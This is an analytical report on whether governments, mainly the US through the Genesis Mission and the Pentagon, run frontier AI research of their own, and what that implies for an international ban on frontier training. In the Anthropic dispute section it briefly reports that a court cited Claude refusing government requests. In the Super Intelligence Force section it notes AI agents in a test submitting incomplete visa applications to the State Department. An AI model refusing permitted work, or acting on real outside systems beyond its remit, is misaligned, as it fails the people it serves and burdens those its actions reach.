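# Whether governments run frontier AI research of their own, and what that means for international agreements on AI

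## What would count as a government frontier research programme

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each of which can write, translate, program, do mathematics and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself. Private companies build these models. Governments fund some of the underlying science, buy the finished products and test some of them, and several have announced models of their own. It is much less clear that any government does the central research itself.

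Whether governments run their own frontier AI research matters for proposals for an international prohibition, meaning a binding rule against training or research beyond a set limit. If they have no such programmes, a prohibition may be easier to agree on now, because governments would be restricting only companies. But states might respond to limits on private work by building the capacity themselves or seizing it. The prohibition would then shift the research from companies to governments, where outsiders might find it harder to monitor.

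Both inferences start from a claim about what states have today, and checking that claim takes some idea of what frontier research consists of.

### What training a frontier model takes

A language model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. During training, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of words) and predicts the next one, and the computer adjusts the weights after each error. Later stages of training reward the model for good answers and for completing tasks. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model without help from the people who made it.

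Frontier AI research runs on specialised chips, linked by the tens of thousands at a single site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. The leading one in March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost roughly $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. The cost and power needs of the leading machines had both doubled every year since 2019.

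By November 2026 the largest AI data centre had passed a gigawatt of power capacity. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at about 946. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The order reverses when the two are compared by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest known data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, the common unit of measurement. Sites on this scale take about two years to build.

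A government can buy chips and power more easily than it can hire research staff. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier work in which research personnel make up a substantial and growing part of development costs. What these staff know is even harder to price, because companies publish little of it. According to Transformer's article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the big companies spend heavily on experiments to learn which training recipes work before they commit to a long and costly run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of the computing OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

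The value of this know-how is disputed. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of what separates developers, finds that scale is the dominant source of progress at the frontier. But the study has little data on large proprietary models, where unpublished methods would matter most. A government that acquired only the chips would get part of the way to the frontier, but it is unclear from the evidence how far.

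### Estimating training compute

Since outsiders cannot inspect most of these inputs, analysts compare models by training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training. For a standard ("dense") language model a simple rule gives a fair approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more when the computer works out how to correct the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take

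6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues put Colossus's theoretical speed at 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second and assume that a training run achieves 40% of a machine's theoretical speed. On those figures, Colossus could finish this run in about nine days, not counting the experiments that come before it.

When analysts apply the rule to a "mixture of experts", a common recent design in which only part of the network processes each token, they count only the active parameters. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, does this and describes the result as an estimate, not a measured total. Its figure for its own model leaves out reinforcement learning (the stage that rewards good answers), and its figures for other models cover different stages of training, so small gaps between two published numbers may not be meaningful.

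A more serious difficulty is that companies that keep their weights closed seldom publish the parameter and token counts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the public record on 62 AI systems, found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. For some closed models, Epoch AI resorts to inferring the compute from benchmark scores, as it did for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

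The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers and tracking institutes appear to have published no estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, some of which probably used more compute. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one year of such growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

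### How far the balance lies with companies

Governments used to own the biggest AI supercomputers. In 2019 the leading one was Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Pilz and colleagues found that companies then held less than 40% of the AI supercomputer performance in their dataset, and public owners about 60%. By 2025 companies held about 80% and public owners about 15%, and the rest was in mixed ownership.

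The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Governments disclose their machines more readily than companies do, so the dataset probably misses a larger share of private computers than of public ones, and the real shift may be larger. The public category also includes universities, so governments' own share is less than 15%.

Epoch AI's online version of the series still ends in 2025. The closest thing to an update measures something slightly different. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the share owned by all Chinese customers together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

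The United States government already appears to own a machine that could conceivably do one large training run. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the largest known public AI supercomputer in early 2025, with 22% of the performance of Colossus. On the assumptions used above, it would need about 40 days for the 6 × 10²⁵ run and about eleven months for one the size of Grok 4's. These estimates are based on theoretical speed and assume that the laboratory would drop all its other work.

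A research programme needs far more computing power than a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that about half of its computing that year went to research and development. El Capitan is equivalent to roughly 44,000 H100s, so OpenAI's research and development alone had roughly twenty times as much computing power.

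A government also does not need to own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, and a government could do the same. A state's share of the world's chips is therefore a weak guide to whether it has a programme, and what it does with the people and the models is better evidence.

### Four kinds of state involvement

A government runs frontier AI research when it employs or commands the researchers, decides what they work on and keeps the resulting weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a possible future of this kind, in which the United States takes direct control of the development of human-level AI. The paper describes present development as mostly private, with very little government oversight.

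Funding is much more common. Governments give grants, subsidise chips and build computers for universities and start-ups, often as part of a sovereign AI policy. Such policies aim to put models or computing power under national control, whether or not they are at the frontier. Funding gives the state influence over where the work happens and whom it serves, but does not by itself give it a research team or a copy of the weights.

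Governments also buy from private companies and direct them. A ministry may only pay for access to a commercial model, on much the same terms as any large customer, but a state can also use its legal powers or shareholdings to tell a company what to build. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the President compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Act might allow the government to monopolise the computers needed for frontier AI without nationalising any firm, though lawyers dispute how far it reaches. A nominally private company under such orders would in practice be close to a state laboratory.

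The last kind is testing models that somebody else has built, for instance for their usefulness in cyberattacks. Testers can learn a great deal about what a model does without learning how to make one. Reporting rules belong here too. A 2023 executive order from President Biden required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results, until the order was revoked in January 2025.

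Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort the policies of nine governments differently. Their "public options", which governments create and run themselves, come closest to running the research, but the term also covers a state data centre or a chatbot for citizens. "Networked collaboration" between universities and public institutes is mostly funding, and "outsourced provision" is mostly buying. "State-corporate fusion", where the state acts through investment funds and state-owned enterprises, falls between directing a company and running it. They leave out regulation, so no category covers testing. Their categories suit a study of who provides AI to the public. A prohibition, however, has to consider who could continue the research if the companies stopped, and running a public chatbot on a purchased model adds almost nothing to a government's ability to do that.

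### The four criteria

A state frontier programme, in the sense used from here on, is research that meets all of the following:

1. It produces general-purpose models. Systems for weather forecasting, protein design or missile guidance do not qualify, however advanced.
2. Its training compute lies within about a factor of ten of the largest known run. With Grok 4 as the yardstick, that means at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
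3. It includes original work on training methods. Adapting a model that a company has released, or following a published recipe, falls short.
4. The government controls the staff, the agenda and the model weights.

The factor of ten is a working choice, not derived from theory. At fivefold growth a year, it amounts to a lag of about seventeen months. A programme that close can still matter in negotiations, and the margin is wide enough that a modest error in an estimate will not change whether the programme counts. The resulting threshold falls between two that regulators have used, 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in the Biden order. It is also generous to states, because a project at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count even if the largest unpublished run has reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times as much.

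Metabrain, a model from the Saudi state-controlled oil company Aramco, shows how the second criterion works. Epoch AI lists it among models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵, about a forty-fifth of Grok 4's figure. A factor of ten excludes Metabrain on compute, while a factor of a hundred would include it. It would then still have to meet the other criteria, and state ownership of a company is weaker than control over its researchers and weights.

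The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply, because control comes in degrees and governments rarely publish the terms of their control. A government could also keep a programme entirely secret. Epoch AI's ranking of data centres starts at roughly 100 megawatts for American sites, but a machine with El Capitan's performance and Colossus's efficiency would need only about 66 megawatts. A government could therefore, in principle, pass the compute test with a computer too small for that ranking, so a state's absence from the public lists is some evidence that it has no such programme, but well short of proof.

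## The United States: the Energy Department's Genesis Mission

The United States government's most prominent civilian AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, whose goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The department owns 17 national laboratories and several of the world's fastest supercomputers, including El Capitan, so it is probably the civilian agency best placed to train a frontier model.

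The mission's public image is grander than that. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The department has also changed how it describes the research. In July 2026, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) called it "AI-enabled". By October, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) was using "Super Intelligence (SI)" for the same kind of work. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* treats the new label as an aspiration.

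### What exists after a year

The order, as quoted by the supercomputing commentator Glenn Lockwood, tells the department to use federal data "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents". A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to particular tasks. The models behind ChatGPT are foundation models for language. A scientific foundation model may instead learn from molecular structures or power-grid records, and may be unable to hold a conversation.

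To support this work, the order establishes an American Science and Security Platform to link the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and scientific datasets. The department has since unveiled the platform and is giving grant winners access, which includes computing time, software for running AI agents and, according to the department, advanced AI models that industry partners supply. Much of the data is not ready. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told FedScoop that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard but that a huge effort remained.

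Two smaller bodies do the groundwork. The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, connects the laboratories with universities and companies to develop AI for science. The American Science Cloud is a shared service for data and models. Lockwood lists $30 million for the consortium and $40 million for the cloud in the funding the department announced in December 2025. Executive Gov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) reports that their first joint product, Genesis Agent Skills, came out in October 2026. It is a free package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. For example, a scientist can ask such a tool to check a program for safety problems, and the tool draws on the laboratories' advice. The package helps scientists use a capable model, but they still have to get that model from somebody else.

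Most of the mission's visible activity is research grants. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the first year counts 297 projects at 369 institutions, which work on 33 national "challenges" in fields such as energy, health and space. Of the first 278 awards, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Phase I grants last six to nine months and pay less than $1 million each, which Lockwood considers only enough to get a hint that an idea is good. The 12 larger Phase II grants of October 2026 total $159 million, or about $13 million each. The largest award in the July round was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy.

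### The supercomputers

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the only new machine the department has so far counted as deployed. It has a little over 4,000 AMD chips and opened to scientists in mid-November 2026, several months later than the laboratory had planned. TechRadar gives its peak speed as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. That is a tenth of the theoretical speed of xAI's Colossus in March 2025, and the comparison probably overstates Lux's relative speed, because chips run faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in more precise formats.

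The Genesis Mission gets only half of Lux's computing time. Oak Ridge sells the other half for commercial use, and AMD, which helped pay for the machine, will use part of that half for its development work. A larger successor, Discovery, should arrive in 2028.

The bigger plans are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) promised two machines there. Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, was due in 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, had no stated date. In May 2026 the AI news site gentic.news reported that Equinox was being set up and that Solstice would use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The department's fact sheet of 24 November describes Lux as the mission's first supercomputer, which suggests that Equinox was not yet in service.

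Solstice may be a long way off. The department's announcement mentions shared investment and computing power but doesn't say who will own the machine, and Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for it or where it would be built. In July 2026 Argonne was still looking for money. It asked companies how they might help build a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center" with 100,000 chips, as Smith reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026). Smith does not mention Solstice, but the site, chip count and main supplier all match, so this is probably the same project under another name. The laboratory expected private investors to finance much of it and estimated that the first phase would cost at least $6 billion over 18 months, so that phase is unlikely to be finished before 2028.

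Even at full size, the centre would have half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, though its chips would be newer. Colossus 2 is far larger than the original.

### The money

The White House says that the federal government has committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, gave this figure at the mission's first summit in July, as Burt reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop attributes the commitments to about 15 agencies, while the department says in its fact sheet that 20 agencies are participating.

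It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money. Lockwood argues that the department relabelled existing research funds in its two early announcements, of $320 million in December 2025 and $293 million in March 2026. He believes the $293 million came out of other offices' research budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to win it back. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research money (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Researchers had some reason to worry, because the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would have cut the department's Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion (FedScoop, *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*).

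The same proposal asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum to set up several AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that allows at most about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices. The two figures cover different things, so the second is not simply a cut from the first. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that the draft provides $54.2 billion for the whole department, of which the mission would get less than 1%. The $467.8 million is also about a thirteenth of what Argonne hopes to raise privately for the first phase of its centre.

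In late November Congress had not yet agreed on a final figure. The department was running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December.

Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, up from the total of just over $800 million that the Department of Energy announced in July on its overview page *The Genesis Mission*. FedScoop describes these contributions as computing, access to models and tokens (prepaid use of a model). Burt reports that Microsoft is giving $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million is engineering and other support. Such contributions are worth less to a would-be frontier laboratory than the same amount in cash, because the company decides what it supplies and keeps the models.

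Federal and industry commitments total about $7.5 billion. That is close to the cost of Colossus's hardware, but the mission has to spread the money over hundreds of projects.

### The models

Many of the models that Genesis pays for are designed for a particular field. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads GridFM 2.0, which is meant to simulate up to a billion states of the electricity grid in 24 hours. A team at the University of California San Diego is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for designing crops and microbes. Oak Ridge uses Lux to run what TechRadar calls a foundation model factory, which produces custom models for problems such as the fine structure of 3D-printed alloys.

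Language models play a smaller part. gentic.news reports that Nvidia has released an open-source model trained on 1.5 million physics papers and then further trained on 100,000 papers about nuclear fusion. At a generous 10,000 tokens a paper, the 1.5 million papers would total 15 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 20 trillion in the earlier example.

Argonne also has its own language-model project, AuroraGPT, named after the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. The project aims to build models for scientific use. It resembles a company's frontier research more closely than most of the mission's projects do, because laboratory scientists train the models themselves.

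The most ambitious language model under the Genesis name is Genesis-Science-1. The department announced it in July 2026 with Arcee AI, an American company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. The model is meant to carry out entire scientific computing tasks, such as modernising an old Fortran program or taking over a half-finished series of simulations, and to leave a record that researchers can check. It will be trained in "workbenches", which reconstruct real research tasks with their data, tools, partial results and errors.

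According to Arcee AI (2026), the company will find the computing power, curate the training data, run every stage of training and release the model. The national laboratories will supply scientific material that has passed a release review, define the tasks, design the tests and judge the results. In its announcement, Arcee does not say whose machines it will use, but it invites infrastructure providers to offer more capacity, so it evidently does not expect the department's supercomputers to cover all its needs.

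The announcement also leaves open how large the model will be. Arcee's biggest earlier model, Trinity Large, is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters. Suppose that Genesis-Science-1 followed the same design with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion were active at a time. To reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold for a state frontier programme, it would need

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

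or about 170 trillion, more than eight times the number in the earlier example. A young company working to a short schedule is unlikely to train on that scale.

The schedule was short. Arcee wanted the first scientific texts by 20 August and the material for later training stages by 14 September. The department then extended the first application deadline by about a week and said it would open further rounds roughly every three months, according to Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. Apparently, no finished model had been publicly reported by late November.

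### Genesis against the four criteria

Most Genesis models are too specialised to count as general-purpose. AuroraGPT and Genesis-Science-1 are closer, because a language model that can read papers, write programs and use tools has abilities well beyond science. Genesis-Science-1 could reasonably count as general-purpose once it exists.

No known Genesis model comes near the compute threshold. El Capitan could in theory handle a training run that large, but there is no public sign that the Department of Energy has attempted or scheduled one, and the department has divided its new computing time among many projects. The plans for Argonne are less clear. The department said in 2025 that Equinox and Solstice would let researchers train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". If "frontier" has its usual meaning there, the department intends to do frontier AI research of its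 own. But in a press release about new computers, the word may mean little more than "advanced", and Solstice still needs investors.

The mission does better on original research into training methods. ModCon has a team for basic AI research and development, and TechRadar notes that Oak Ridge's older Frontier supercomputer has already trained models with a trillion parameters. Spreading a model of that size over thousands of chips is a hard engineering problem, and working on it gives the laboratories experience that few organisations outside the companies have. However, a parameter count does not show how many tokens a model was trained on, so it is not evidence of a full frontier training run. Arcee is responsible for the work on training methods for Genesis-Science-1, and the department plans to use Nvidia's training software for the Argonne machines.

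The government has the most control over the agenda, because the department chooses the challenges and selects the projects. It has less control over the people, since contractors manage nearly all the national laboratories and employ their staff, and universities lead most of the first grants. It has the least control over the model weights. The companies that lend their models to the mission can keep the weights. Arcee will publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, which will let the US government and every other government keep a copy permanently.

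Genesis therefore falls short of a state frontier programme, most clearly on compute and on control of the weights. This judgement covers only the mission's public, civilian side. Genesis also has national-security aims, including designing weapons systems faster, and the laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons take part in it.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

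The comparison with the Manhattan Project has some basis. Oak Ridge and Argonne both grew out of that project, and Genesis also brings together scientists, the military side of government and industry under a presidential order. If the US government decided to build frontier models itself, it would probably turn to these laboratories and their staff.

Genesis is organised very differently from the weapons programme of the 1940s. The government then wanted a weapon that no company was making, so it paid for the research and the factories, directed the contractors who ran them and kept the product for itself. Private companies already have frontier AI, and Genesis brings it to scientists. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website describes the purpose as "AI for discovery, not automation" and lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the collaborators. GovCIO Media's *Genesis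 Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying that the government is "not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

A ban on frontier training would leave almost all of the 297 projects untouched if the limit were set near the present frontier, so the department would have to give up little of its own work. But its scientists rely on commercial models, and if the companies had to stop training better ones, the scientists would have only the models that already exist. The department could then oppose the ban, or ask for an exemption to train models itself.

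The Energy Department already has a reason to want its own models. According to Arcee AI, the weights are open because the laboratories may need to run a model on their own computers, keep one version for years and avoid depending permanently on an outside supplier. Today, those needs are an argument for a modest scientific model from a small company. Under a ban that applied only to private firms, they could support a much larger one. If Argonne finds its investors, that model could be trained on a 100,000-chip machine on the grounds of a government laboratory.

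## The United States: defence and intelligence agencies

The armed forces and intelligence agencies have far larger budgets than the Genesis Mission and much more practice at keeping secrets, so a state frontier programme would be more likely to begin there. But as far as is publicly known, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) mostly buys its AI. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The office's announcement describes frontier companies as leading "development of the most advanced AI models" (CDAO, 2025).

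A ceiling is the most the department may spend, so actual spending may be lower. Even at their ceilings, the four contracts would total $800 million, about a ninth of the cost of the hardware for xAI's Colossus.

### How the Pentagon uses company models

The Pentagon has since moved these models onto its classified networks. In May 2026 eight companies signed agreements covering Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for systems that hold secret and more sensitive data. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute described below.

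The department's platform for everyday work, GenAI.mil, added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes the ChatGPT version as a day-to-day assistant and the Grok version as a productivity tool.

The Pentagon recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The official was answering criticism that the department is slow, and may have chosen its fastest example. But if the military can get a frontier model within days of its release, it has little reason to spend billions of dollars building its own.

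Less is public about the intelligence agencies, whose best-documented role is testing AI models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for AI developers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, evaluates new models against a secret benchmark to decide which count as frontier models.

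### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's reliance on companies became a public problem in early 2026. It wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government stop its contractors from using a company's products. He issued the formal decision on 3 March. The Pentagon also ended Anthropic's $200 million contract (eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*).

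At the time, American forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving off them (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Insiders told Axios that Claude was far better for warfare than anything else on the market, and that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close (*Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

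Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, played down the problem. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that the replacements worked in much the same way and that he expected minimal disruption, though he acknowledged that Claude was particularly good at coding. Michael had a decision to defend and the insiders were anonymous, so each account is weak evidence on its own. Michael and the insiders agree, however, that the replacements would come from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

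Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company on the first law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against it for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the second law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The rulings differ mainly because the appeals court, by two votes to one, read the second law as not requiring bad intent by the supplier, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk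 Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Part of the appeals court's reasoning applies to every company that trains and updates a model for the Pentagon. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government customers, once the model was in use. The judges still found a risk, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The court also relied on occasions when Claude had refused requests, so the ruling does not extend to all suppliers. But a government that took the reasoning about training and updates seriously would want to control the training.

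The Pentagon has instead looked for more suppliers. An official told DefenseScoop that the department would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single company. The Pentagon also remains interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities, according to 17 former national security officials who asked the court in October to reconsider.

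### Whether the Pentagon trains models of its own

Stanley's comments in March 2026 are the closest thing to a public sign that the Pentagon is building its own general-purpose model. He said that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs [large language models] into the appropriate government-owned environments" and that engineering work on them had begun. He more likely meant that the Pentagon was installing other companies' models on its own computers, though he could have meant that it was training models. Bloomberg's description of an effort to "install" a different model supports the first reading, as does the fact that the products that followed in May and August came from companies.

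As of late November 2026, there appears to be no public report of the Pentagon training a general-purpose model from scratch, so the scale of any such work is unknown. Military laboratories could easily have trained smaller or specialised models without announcing them.

The Pentagon has discussed setting up secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which cites an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Until now, the models could be used to process classified documents but not trained on them. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearances, and the first trials would use unclassified material.

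This would be adaptation, not frontier research, and it needs far less computing. Suppose the Pentagon had a company train a model with 100 billion active parameters on ten million classified reports of 1,000 tokens each. The formula for training compute gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

or about an eight-thousandth of the threshold for a state frontier programme. On the same assumptions as before, El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer at Livermore, could finish in about six minutes. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning could multiply the cost many times and still leave it tiny beside a frontier run.

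Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than computing. Intelligence agencies divide their secrets into compartments and let analysts see only what they need. A model trained on reports from many compartments may reveal secrets from one to a user cleared only for another. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that if every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An agency could train a separate version for each compartment, but each would then learn from less material. The same worry would apply to a model the government built itself.

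### The Super Intelligence Force

The newest federal body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, is a task force of senior officials who coordinate policy, not the laboratory its name suggests. They report to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026, shortly after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). An executive order of 29 September had called for its creation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

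Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The reported charter names three vice chairs: Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times also lists Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth as members, and former White House AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

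The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started its 120-day working period (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report to Trump is due around 12 February 2027. Its subjects include security risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The members also commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

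So far the Force has acted more like a supervisor than a developer. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case was an Anthropic test in which AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Clayton told an interviewer that Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat", and said it should stay informed without holding companies back (MeriTalk, 2026).

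The White House has released few details about the Force, and has published no research budget for it or mandate to build models. The reported tasks involve neither chips nor research staff. Trump said that the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)), a goal broad enough to cover almost any activity. If the administration later decided to start a state programme, the Force would be an obvious place to plan it, because its members include the heads of intelligence and of military research.

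### What a secret programme would have to hide

Everything so far is based on what the agencies have disclosed. They could be running a frontier programme in secret, and how easily they could hide it depends heavily on its size.

A programme that only just met the compute threshold would be fairly easy to conceal. A machine with El Capitan's performance could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 33 days. At Colossus's prices and efficiency, it would cost about $1.5 billion in hardware and draw 66 megawatts. That cost is about 1.5% of a year's American intelligence spending, which has recently exceeded $100 billion. The government publishes the overall totals for this spending but not most of the breakdown, and the Pentagon also runs classified research programmes.

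The agencies might not even have to buy a new computer for a secret training run. The El Capitan supercomputer already does classified work on nuclear weapons, so outsiders cannot see everything that runs on it. Using it for secret training would add nothing to the government's chip purchases and little to its power demand. However, the weapons scientists would lose the whole machine for a month and would ask for an explanation.

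Matching a leading company would be much harder. OpenAI's research and development in 2025 used roughly the equivalent of 850,000 H100 chips. At Colossus's prices and efficiency, that many would cost about $30 billion and need nearly 1,300 megawatts, more than the largest data centre in Epoch AI's ranking. Newer chips would reduce both the cost and the power needed, and the agencies could spread the load over several sites. But they would still need a large share of a year's intelligence budget, and they would have to compete for chips from a handful of suppliers. Builders, utilities and satellite companies would also each see part of the project.

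The agencies could instead rent computing power from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already work with the Pentagon on its classified networks, and chips that a cloud company bought for a secret customer would look like its other chips. The power demand would be harder to hide than the purchases, because Epoch AI also tracks the companies' sites.

An agency would find it harder to hide AI researchers than computers. The economist Sebastien Laye argued in the Washington Examiner article *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the most prominent researchers had gathered in a few commercial laboratories, and that almost all the leading teams had their origins in Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In a field this small, colleagues and journalists would notice if several dozen well-known researchers left for jobs they could not discuss. An agency could train less famous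 people, but they would have to work out for themselves much of what the companies do not publish.

A company could also run a secret project for the government in its own buildings, using its own chips and employees with security clearances. If the government set the agenda and held the model weights, this would count as a state frontier programme, and it would be the hardest kind to detect from outside. It would also depend on employees keeping quiet, and AI workers have become outspoken. More than 1,300 have called for the country to slow development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

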